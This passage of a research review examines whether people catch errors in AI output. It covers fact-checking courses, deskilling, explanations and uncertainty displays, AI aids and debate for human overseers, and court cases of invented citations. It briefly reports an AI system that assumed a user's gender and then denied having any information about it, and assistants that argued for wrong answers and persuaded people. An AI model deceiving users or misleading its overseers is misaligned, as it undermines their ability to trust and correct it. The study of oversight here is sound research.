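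Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, compared 136 first-year students who had lessons in lateral reading with 94 who did not. The lessons took six class sessions, with three online assignments for practice. Afterwards, students who had taken them were more likely to read laterally and to judge correctly whether a source was trustworthy. The same four instructors taught both groups, so differences between teachers are unlikely to explain the result.

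Students who already knew more about the media did not benefit more, but those who attempted more of the online assignments did. Practice may explain this, although keener students probably did more of the assignments. The final test came about two weeks after the last lesson, so the study didn't measure whether the improvement lasted longer than that.

A larger study in Canada followed some pupils for longer. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, in *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, report on 2,278 pupils who took a course called CTRL-F. They compared 316 of these pupils with 287 whose classes had the same teachers but not the course. Before the lessons, pupils often said they preferred some lateral reading strategies but rarely used them. Afterwards, those who took the course used them more than the comparison group did. A later test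 of 994 pupils showed that they had kept their gains.

*The Evidence*, the CTRL-F programme's own summary, reports that the later test took place six weeks after the course. It also reports that pupils read laterally 11% of the time before the lessons and 59% afterwards. That is a large improvement, but even in a test, pupils still didn't use the method about 40% of the time.

Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues ran the largest trial, reported in *Countering Misinformation Early*, with 13,500 students in 583 villages in Bihar, India. They worked with a state agency to give pupils a four-month course on misinformation. Months after the course ended, according to ThePrint, pupils were still better at telling true information from false. The course taught health facts as well as skills and tried to change social norms, so its success isn't evidence for lateral reading in particular.

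All these courses dealt with ordinary online information, such as websites and news stories. Their results suggest that schools can teach people to investigate a source, and that the skill can last for at least a few weeks. They don't show that pupils will recognise when a chatbot's answer needs investigating. Doing well on a test is also different from checking sources habitually. The college students, for example, completed their tests as homework, so they knew they were expected to judge the material.

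### Whether checking is one skill or many

Literacy researchers have long disagreed about whether a skill learned in one setting carries over to another. In *Literacy in Theory and Practice* (1984), the anthropologist Brian Street criticised what he called the autonomous model, which treats literacy as a general skill that improves people's thinking wherever they acquire it. He proposed an "ideological" model instead, in which people learn to read and write as part of particular practices, such as worship, trade or schooling, and each setting has its own rules about who may question a text.

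The two models make different predictions about teaching people to check AI output. If checking is a general skill, a pupil who learns to investigate websites in a civics class should later investigate a chatbot's claims at work. If it depends on the setting, she may stop checking in an office that counts the letters she sends and where nobody else opens the references. She would need practice on the office's own letters, time to read them and permission to hold one back.

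For *Civic Online Reasoning Across the Curriculum*, McGrew and Breakstone (2022) added lessons on judging online sources to ninth-grade biology and geography classes. The 574 pupils tested improved significantly. Teachers can therefore build this kind of lesson into ordinary subjects, as Street's view would recommend. But the figures compare pupils before and after the lessons, so something else could have contributed to the improvement. To test the two models well, researchers could teach people to check one kind of material and then watch what they do with another, preferably outside school.

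Some of the evidence favours Street. The Canadian pupils could prefer a method without using it, and students who learned to find planted Ts got no better at finding Os. But finding letters on a screen is very different from reading a report, so the main reason to tie lessons to a particular job is caution. A course that uses the documents people actually handle should work whichever model is right.

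### Whether AI literacy reduces mistakes

AI literacy means knowing what AI systems do, where they fail and how to judge their output, though definitions often include more. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) uses a definition by Long and Magerko, which includes communicating and collaborating with AI, and another by Ng and colleagues, which adds ethical issues. The OECD and the European Commission have drawn up an AI literacy framework for schools, and the OECD plans to include media and AI literacy in its 2029 PISA tests of 15-year-olds. The term also appears in the EU's AI Act.

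This definition is so broad that somebody can have high AI literacy without being good at catching errors. AI literacy is also hard to measure. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Assess AI Literacy* that people's ratings of their own AI literacy do not match their results on objective tests, so a course that raises only self-ratings may not have taught people much.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a short exercise in which people played a language model going through training. The 141 people who did the exercise rated their AI literacy at 55.2 points on average, compared with 51.4 for the 133 people in a control group. Trust in AI fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 among those who did the exercise and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the control group, possibly because both groups had learned about AI's limitations.

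Lower trust isn't necessarily an improvement. Suppose a user rejects 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and training makes her more suspicious of all answers but no better at telling right from wrong. If she now rejects 60% of wrong answers, signal detection theory implies that she will also reject about 22% of right ones. If 10 of every 100 answers are wrong, she catches two more errors but also rejects about eleven more right answers. To reduce overreliance without increasing underreliance, training has to improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (their sensitivity, or d′), not just lower their threshold for suspicion.

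*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) comes close to testing this. In the study, middle-school pupils attended a short workshop and then solved science problems with a language model. Some of the prompts, or requests to the model, left out information the model needed. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted fewer of these vague prompts than other pupils did, and asked more follow-up questions. Their judgements of whether the model's responses were correct also depended more on how complete the prompt was.

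But they were only slightly better overall than the other pupils at telling vague prompts from complete ones, and the difference could be chance. Some of the change may therefore have come from general suspicion. The follow-up questions are more encouraging, because a pupil who asks for missing information can improve a poor answer without rejecting a good one.

In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues asked people to solve logic problems with ChatGPT's help and estimate how well they had done. People with higher AI literacy estimated their performance less accurately. This correlation doesn't show that learning about AI made them worse judges, but it does suggest that a company should not let staff skip checks just because they know a lot about AI.

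### How delegation affects the skill of checking

Checking an answer often takes the same skill as producing it. An accountant who stops preparing accounts may gradually get worse at spotting strange entries in accounts that an AI system prepares. Bainbridge made a similar point about plant operators who only monitor an automated process.

In the rule for deciding whether to check, this loss lowers d, the chance that a check finds an error. If lack of practice cut d from 0.6 to 0.15, the value of checking the £100 pump would fall from £6 to £1.50, less than the £2 the check costs. Someone who has lost enough skill may therefore be right to stop checking, even though the machine is no more reliable than before.

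People may not notice how much practice they are giving up. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that they would use AI on 20% of easy tasks, but people used it on 38%. The tasks included adding 27 and 56 and naming the colour that white and black make. The experiment found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort.

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) suggests another reason heavy users might check less. People normally slow down when a task feels difficult, but an instant, fluent answer removes that feeling. The review links this to accepting answers without verifying them, especially among novices. People could skip verification even if their skills were intact, so worse performance without AI doesn't always mean they have lost an ability.

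### A month of judging news with a chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, MIT Media Lab, 2025) tested whether people learn to recognise fake news by discussing it with a chatbot. Of the 105 adults recruited in the United States and Britain, 67 completed three sessions over four weeks and passed the attention checks.

In each session, participants judged whether four news pictures with headlines were real or fake. They then discussed the same four with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items on their own. Half the items they discussed were real news, and half were AI-generated fakes.

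| Judgements | Result |
|---|---|
| With the chatbot, compared with just before | 21 percentage points more accurate on average |
| On new items after using it, week 4 compared with week 0 | 15.3 points less accurate |
| At the start of a session, week 4 compared with week 0 | 6.8 points less accurate, which could be chance |

The 15-point fall compares the judgements people made straight after using the chatbot in the first session with those they made straight after using it in the last. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, an article by Conner-Simons for MIT, wrongly describes it as a decline from before the study started. When participants arrived for the last session, before using the chatbot again, they were only 6.8 points worse than at the beginning. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7.

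Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness contributed to the larger fall, and that people partly recovered between sessions. That explanation fits the results better than a lasting loss of skill. Accuracy fell on fakes but hardly changed on real news, so participants may have become less suspicious.

The study had no group that did the same task without AI, so the chatbot may not have caused the decline. People could have become bored, or the later items could have been harder, since there were only 49. The researchers had also removed six items that the chatbot misjudged, so participants had good reason to trust it. Their growing tendency to agree with it doesn't show that they would have accepted its mistakes.

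About a quarter of participants came to believe that the chatbot was teaching them, although the group as a whole did not improve. The researchers classed another fifth as "Dependency Developers", people who had become more passive. This category is weak evidence, because the paper uses the same participant's remarks to illustrate both "Dependency Developers" and "Growing Skeptics", people who had become more critical of the AI.

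People whose conversations with the chatbot included more guiding questions were better at detecting fake news afterward. But they were also better at it beforehand, and that correlation was stronger (0.46, compared with 0.29 afterward). The questions may have taught them something, or the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

### Doctors before and after using AI

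In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some endoscopists now use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres where this AI came into routine use. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months after.

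A fall of six percentage points could matter a great deal to patients, and it occurred in ordinary practice over 1,443 procedures. But the researchers didn't assign patients or doctors at random. Patients examined without AI after the centres introduced it may have differed from the earlier ones, and the season or another change at the centres could also have affected the results. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for some differences, but they couldn't adjust for all of them.

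A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted the share of procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
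|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, but the difference almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the procedures. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the doctors to learn from the AI and keep the improvement, so the trial is evidence against lasting learning as well as lasting harm. The evidence about the inexperienced group is weaker because three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase.

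For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). In Poland, the adjusted odds ratio for adenomas was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap, so both studies are compatible with a modest decline, though they measured slightly different things.

The Polish doctors were also working at centres that still used AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Switching back and forth might make people less watchful whenever the AI is off, without damaging their underlying ability. The MIT results would fit that explanation, since the clearest decline came immediately after people used the chatbot. Neither medical study tested this explanation directly. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing measurable from AI, so they may never have depended on it much.

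### Skills that people can afford to lose

People have stopped practising many skills because machines do the work well enough. Someone who uses a calculator may forget how to do long division without making worse decisions. Calculators rarely get a sum wrong, so most mistakes come from typing the wrong number or choosing the wrong calculation. To catch those mistakes, the user needs a rough idea of how large the answer should be, which doesn't require long division.

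The important difference is whether checking a machine's work requires the skill that the machine has replaced. It doesn't for long division, or for the steps of a proof that Lean has checked. A mathematician who lets Lean check those steps still has to read the theorem's definitions, and so keeps practising the part that Lean cannot check. But an endoscopist can notice a growth that the AI has missed only by searching the bowel much as she would without it.

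Losing a skill is also less dangerous when a reliable substitute is always available. A shopkeeper whose calculator breaks can borrow another while the customer waits. But a doctor may have to finish a procedure without AI, and a pilot has to land the aircraft if the autopilot fails. Doctors and pilots therefore need to keep these skills even if the machine is usually better.

Students and trainees may never acquire the skill at all. An experienced programmer who lets AI write routine code can still draw on years of finding faults in her own code. A beginner who accepts the same code has less experience to draw on, and seeing it pass tests won't teach him to recognise the errors the tests miss.

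Regular practice without the machine may preserve a skill that people still need. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control a plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. Doctors could similarly practise finding growths in recorded colonoscopies, without withholding useful AI from patients.

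## Whether explanations, warnings and AI assistants help people catch errors

A designer can change what checkers see, rather than changing the checkers themselves through training and practice. For example, the designer can add an explanation to each answer or a warning underneath it. Many of these aids cost little, and a company can give them to millions of users at once.

Like training, an aid should make people better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. A simple way to measure this is to subtract the share of wrong outputs people accept from the share of right outputs they accept. Suppose a doctor accepts 90% of a chatbot's right doses and 60% of its wrong ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. If a warning lowers these figures to 75% and 45%, she accepts fewer wrong doses but also fewer right ones, and the gap is still 30 points. If an aid lowers only her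 acceptance of wrong doses, to 40%, the gap grows to 50 points. This measure is cruder than d′ but easier to calculate.

### Explanations

Chatbots usually explain their answers, even when the user doesn't ask. An explanation could help a reader catch an error by showing her a step that she knows is false or that doesn't follow from the one before. It can also just make the answer more persuasive. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates three qualities that people easily confuse. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a reader, faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and useful if it helps the reader do something, such as make a better decision. A plausible explanation that isn't faithful can give people unwarranted confidence.

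Before chatbots became common, researchers already knew of the risk that explanations could make people accept a recommendation even when it is wrong. Shi and colleagues cite *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, published by Bansal and colleagues in 2021, as evidence of this effect.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with answers written by ChatGPT. They gave 308 American adults eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw ChatGPT's answers as coming from a fictional AI system called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search for themselves.

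| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The first gap is negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound better than the right ones.

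Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. The increase was larger for right answers, but the researchers report no significant difference between the two increases. Explanations also made people more confident and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave a right answer without sources, 71% of participants wrote a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, and 28% did if it had one.

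The researchers only had to ask ChatGPT why a wrong answer was correct, and it gave a paragraph of reasons. These paragraphs had the same form as its explanations for right answers, so the presence of an explanation gave participants no reason to believe an answer.

Asking for more explanation may not help either. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them try again using prompts such as "Explain step by step" or a request for sources. People gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

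These results seem to conflict with those of Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations that made checking easier reduced overreliance on hard tasks. The results probably differ because some explanations are easier to check than others. People in that study solved mazes, so they could follow a suggested route and see whether it hit a wall, whereas a paragraph about the population of Brazil mostly contains more facts to look up.

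### Source links and visible contradictions

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Sources without an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the benefit for wrong answers, and people accepted them 77% of the time.

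Links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, and people opened a source on only about a quarter of the occasions when they had one. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% when no sources were offered. People chose whether to click, so those who did may also have been more careful in other ways.

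Even among people who opened a source, 63% of answers were wrong when Theta was wrong. The researchers found that all the links were real and relevant and that the pages tended to be accurate, which is not always the case when people use chatbots in ordinary life. Some participants treated the presence of links as a sign of quality. Twenty-nine said they had gone against Theta's answer because it gave no sources, which is a poor rule if right answers sometimes lack sources.

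Contradictions inside an answer are easier to check, because the reader needs only the answer. One of Theta's explanations contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Another contained the claim that skin has more water than lungs, followed by figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

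People accepted about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation, 83.3% of those with a consistent explanation, and 69.7% of those with an explanation that contradicted itself. A visible contradiction therefore seems mainly to cancel the explanation's persuasive effect, and people still accepted most of the answers that figures in the explanation disproved.

This part of the evidence is weaker because the researchers found the contradictions rather than adding them. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one, and those three questions may also have differed from the others in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment didn't test whether people would wrongly reject a right answer over a harmless slip. Designers also can't rely on contradictions to reveal errors, since the other nine explanations for wrong answers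 had none.

### Stated uncertainty

A chatbot could display how likely each answer is to be wrong, so that people could spend their time checking the doubtful ones. This works only if the displayed doubt is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Shi and colleagues tested two models' stated confidence by measuring how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet scored 0.73 and Gemini 0.68.

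Developers often try to improve a model's confidence figures by calibrating them, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. But calibration doesn't necessarily help people find errors. A model that is right on 65% of questions could label every answer "65% confident". The figure would be perfectly calibrated on average, but it wouldn't show the user which answers to check.

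Language models also produce long answers in which some parts are more doubtful than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether showing doubt in finer detail helps. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw doubtful words shaded in red. Everyone could open the model's links or search Google.

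| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

Shading the words made people accept about 6 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers, so it did not help them tell the two apart. The gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers did not differ by a statistically significant amount between groups, though it looked smaller with a single score. Final accuracy was similar in all four groups, at 62% to 66%.

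One likely problem is that word-level scores measure the probability the model assigned to each word. A model may split its probability between "large" and "big", where the choice doesn't matter, and then assign a high probability to a false number. Someone who sees little red in the answer may be reassured.

By contrast, people who saw the diagram of steps clicked links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no information about uncertainty, and they searched the web less. (Some of the paper's other figures for clicking don't fit these, so the direction of the difference is more dependable than its size.) Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without leaving the page. Reading through the parts of the answer may also have made people feel they had checked it. They were no less accurate than the others,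 though, so the searches they skipped may not have helped much on questions this hard.

The displays differed in both their design and their method of estimating doubt, so the level of detail alone may not explain the results. The scores came from a small, older model, and the researchers kept its overconfident ones because people meet such scores in practice. Better scores might improve people's decisions.

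Words can also express doubt. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is uncertainty, but..." was less effective. The phrase is useful only if the model attaches it mostly to wrong answers, because a phrase that opens every reply is only a general warning.

### General warnings

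Most chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. The warning is the same under every answer, so it can at best make people more suspicious of all answers, but can't help them decide which ones to doubt.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students who saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who saw no warning. In another, a measure that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. The German team also found that a warning about unknown data sources had almost no effect.

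A stronger warning can change behaviour without improving judgement. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered either logic questions from the American law school admission test or questions that asked them to estimate a number from an image. They answered first alone and then again after receiving advice from a language model. The researchers compared a disclaimer about relying on the advice, highlighting of uncertain parts, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. These measures reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice. In some cases people also became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

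Specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and others, in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. For example, a doctor who reads that a chatbot often misjudges doses for patients on dialysis can check those doses and leave the rest, whereas a general disclaimer applies equally to every answer.

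But somebody has to find out where the system fails and update the description when the model changes. The evidence is also thin. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the subject of the answers to see whether people check more on subjects they know to be risky.

### Forced pauses and first guesses

Some designs make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. A program can hide the answer for half a minute, show it only when the user asks, or require the user to answer first. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested them on decisions about nutrition and argued that they can reduce overreliance. In a review of the field, Shi and colleagues also consider them more successful than ordinary explanations.

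A first guess can help because a disagreement with the machine shows the user where to look. Suppose a doctor choosing between two doses would be right 70% of the time on her own, a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 100 cases, they would disagree on 34. The chatbot would be wrong in 7 of those and in 3 of the 66 cases where they agree. If she checked only the disagreements, she would review about a third of the cases, which would include 70% of the chatbot's errors.

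She still has to check the answers on which she and the chatbot disagree. If she always keeps her own answer, she will be right only 70% of the time, the same as without the chatbot. If she always switches to the chatbot's answer, she gains nothing by guessing first. If she tends to make the same mistakes as the chatbot, as people do on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, they will agree on many wrong answers and she will feel more confident in them.

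Making a first guess also doesn't stop people from being talked out of it. Everybody in the experiment with the law school questions answered alone first, but some overreliance remained for the other measures to reduce. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people also committed to an answer before discussing it, yet an assistant that argued for wrong answers persuaded them about half the time when they got no feedback.

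A person can wait through a thirty-second pause without thinking about the answer, and a forced delay did not help people find rare targets on a screen. Someone who has to enter a first guess fifty times a day may also start typing anything just to get to the next page.

### AI assistants for the person checking

An AI assistant can do part of the checking, for instance by suggesting possible answers or breaking a long task into smaller questions. AI safety researchers are especially interested in this help because they expect people will have to judge work beyond their own abilities.

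In the largest test described here, by Shi and colleagues, 416 raters made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items in eight sets. Some items were factual questions. Others asked whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether an AI system's message was deceptive, or whether an agent had behaved suspiciously. At least three people judged each item without help, and at least three judged it with each of two aids.

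One aid used Claude Sonnet to list up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the order and hid the model's confidence so that people would not simply pick its top answer. The other aid used Gemini to split the task into smaller questions. Gemini filled in the answers for which its confidence was high, which people could edit, and left the rest for them.

Neither aid moved overall accuracy far from the 62.5% that people reached alone, because gains on items the models got right offset losses on items they got wrong. On items that Sonnet got wrong on its own, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the list. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the smaller questions. On items the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points.

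The models were right more often than wrong, so a modest gain on many items could offset a large loss on fewer:

| Aid | Items the model got wrong | Items the model got right | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of answers | 34.7% of items × −16.1 = −5.6 | 65.3% of items × 7.3 = +4.8 | −0.8 points |
| Smaller questions | 36.6% of items × −14.4 = −5.3 | 63.4% of items × 11.5 = +7.3 | +2.0 points |

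Both aids made people worse at catching the model's errors, even though the list barely changed overall accuracy and the smaller questions improved it a little. Without help, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items, but with the list that share fell to about 7%. Someone who could always pick the better of the person's and Sonnet's judgements would therefore reach 78% accuracy with unaided people and only about 72% with aided ones.

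The same thing happened with the robot plans. People correctly rejected 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans when they worked alone, but 81.2% with the list and 84.9% with the smaller questions. With the aids, they were also more accurate on safe plans, so the aids seem to have made people more willing to approve plans in general.

### Why the assistants passed on their mistakes

The list of answers was meant to let people recognise a better alternative when the model's top answer was wrong. But when the top answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in the set about deception and 16% of the time in a set about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred.

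In one conversation about eating disorders, an AI system gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet's top answer was that the system had been truthful, and two of the three people who saw its list of answers agreed. The list also included the correct answer, but no new evidence for it.

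The smaller questions often left people with little to do. In a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers. People who read and approve each step may feel they have thought the problem through, when they have mostly followed the model's reasoning.

This aid could mislead people even when Gemini's own conclusion was right. One item asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini found the right director by itself, but the aid didn't show raters that answer. It gave each of the three raters a different starting fact, and each ended up with a different wrong director.

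Shi and colleagues call these observational comparisons, because their records don't show that they assigned people at random to work with or without help. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and only 11 people judged the robot plans unaided, so some of the difference could come from who took part. Each aid also used a different model, so nobody can tell whether a result came from the method or the model. "Wrong" refers to the answer the model gave on its own, which was not always the advice people saw. On two of the sets, the model could search the web when working alone but not when helping people.

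The results also varied widely by task. Both aids raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently, but the list lowered it by 26 points on factual questions that required searching. Even so, with either aid, people did worse on the models' errors and better on everything else, and it is hard to see how differences between the groups of participants alone could produce both effects.

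### Critics and debates

Other assistants look for faults instead of suggesting answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT, a model that criticizes other AI output. According to Shi and colleagues, individual people performed better with CriticGPT than without it, but no better than the model did alone. That is still an improvement for a company that needs a person to make the decision, though it is weaker evidence that the person adds anything.

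A criticism can be easier to check than an answer. If a critic says that line 40 of a program divides by zero when a list is empty, a programmer can test the claim in about a minute by running the program with an empty list. Like the AI reviewers that work without a person, a critic can raise false alarms, and a programmer who meets too many will stop checking its claims.

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that an opponent will point out the weakest part of a false argument, so that persuasive writing no longer helps wrong answers as much as right ones. This works only if lies are harder to defend than the truth, at least in front of a judge who can follow the dispute.

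Experiments on debate have had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that a single round of argument did not help people answer hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helps people supervise experts who may be unreliable, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that more persuasive debaters led to more truthful answers. Shi and colleagues conclude from this research that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

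That may explain much of the difference from their own results. When two debaters have read a long report and the judge has not, each can quote passages that the judge would never have found, so even a weak judge learns something from listening. The raters in Shi and colleagues' study could usually see the whole conversation or plan, and the aids mostly gave them a model's opinion of it, with no rebuttal. Even for the list of answers, which looks a little like a debate, one model wrote all the reasons and no answer was challenged.

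Another approach is to give people the evidence without the model's conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Jain and others (2026) in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that links helped most when no explanation came with them. This approach is much less convenient, because people have to read the evidence and reach a conclusion themselves. They can also still be misled if the model selects evidence for only one side.

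## How courts, journals, newsrooms and software teams check machine-written work

The aids described so far help someone who is deciding alone. At work, people usually pass the result on, as when a lawyer files a brief, a researcher submits a paper or a programmer sends code to a colleague. The institution that receives it can add checks that are unavailable to a single user.

An institution can make a named person answer for the work. When an error mainly hurts a customer, a penalty shifts some of the loss to the person who should have checked. The institution can also keep a record of who approved what and appoint a second reader, who helps to the extent that she catches errors the first one missed. Finally, it can collect errors, because a profession that pools its members' mistakes can learn much faster than a single user how a machine fails.

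### An invented case in a legal brief

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a man sued an airline in a New York federal court over an injury, and the airline asked the judge to dismiss the claim. His lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply, which cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, his lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

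In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions, the judge punished them partly for defending the invented opinions after others had questioned them.

A lawyer who signs a brief in an American federal court vouches for its legal arguments, so she is the first person responsible for checking it. The opposing lawyers read it next, and unlike most second readers, they gain by finding a mistake. The judge and the court's clerks read it too. All of them can look up a cited case by its name, volume and page number. If the case can't be found, the court usually examines the brief more closely, starting by ordering the lawyer to explain the citation.

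Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in April 2025. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). An entry is normally a decision in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI, whether or not the court punished anyone.

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in the database on 12 October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by that date in 2026. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587. A sum of money appears in 158, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204.

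The true number of briefs with invented cases is certainly higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many invented cases go unnoticed, that judges don't always mention the ones they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are hard to search. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers write with AI, so the database can't show what share of them cite invented cases.

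The worldwide count fell during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Some recent decisions may not have reached the database yet. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. He told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered.

### Why penalties did not stop it

A fine has little effect on someone who doesn't suspect an error. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer in Louisiana whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it, believing it was accurate. The judge found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted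 part of his motion.

Another client did much worse, losing the case because of how the lawyer had behaved. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in New York in which the defendant's lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases cited in the brief did not exist. After the court asked him to explain, he filed two more documents with invented cases. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the attorney who had reported the problem.

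Some people cannot easily tell that they are using a chatbot. In November 2026 The Guardian reported that a senior English prosecutor had cited a nonexistent case to the High Court, apparently after reading an AI response that appeared during an internet search. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the report, which says two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". A few days earlier, the barrister Matthew Lee's British tracker had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

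Lawyers who buy a specialist product still need to check its output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and others that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering. Those products have probably improved since, but a lawyer who pays for one may be more inclined to trust it.

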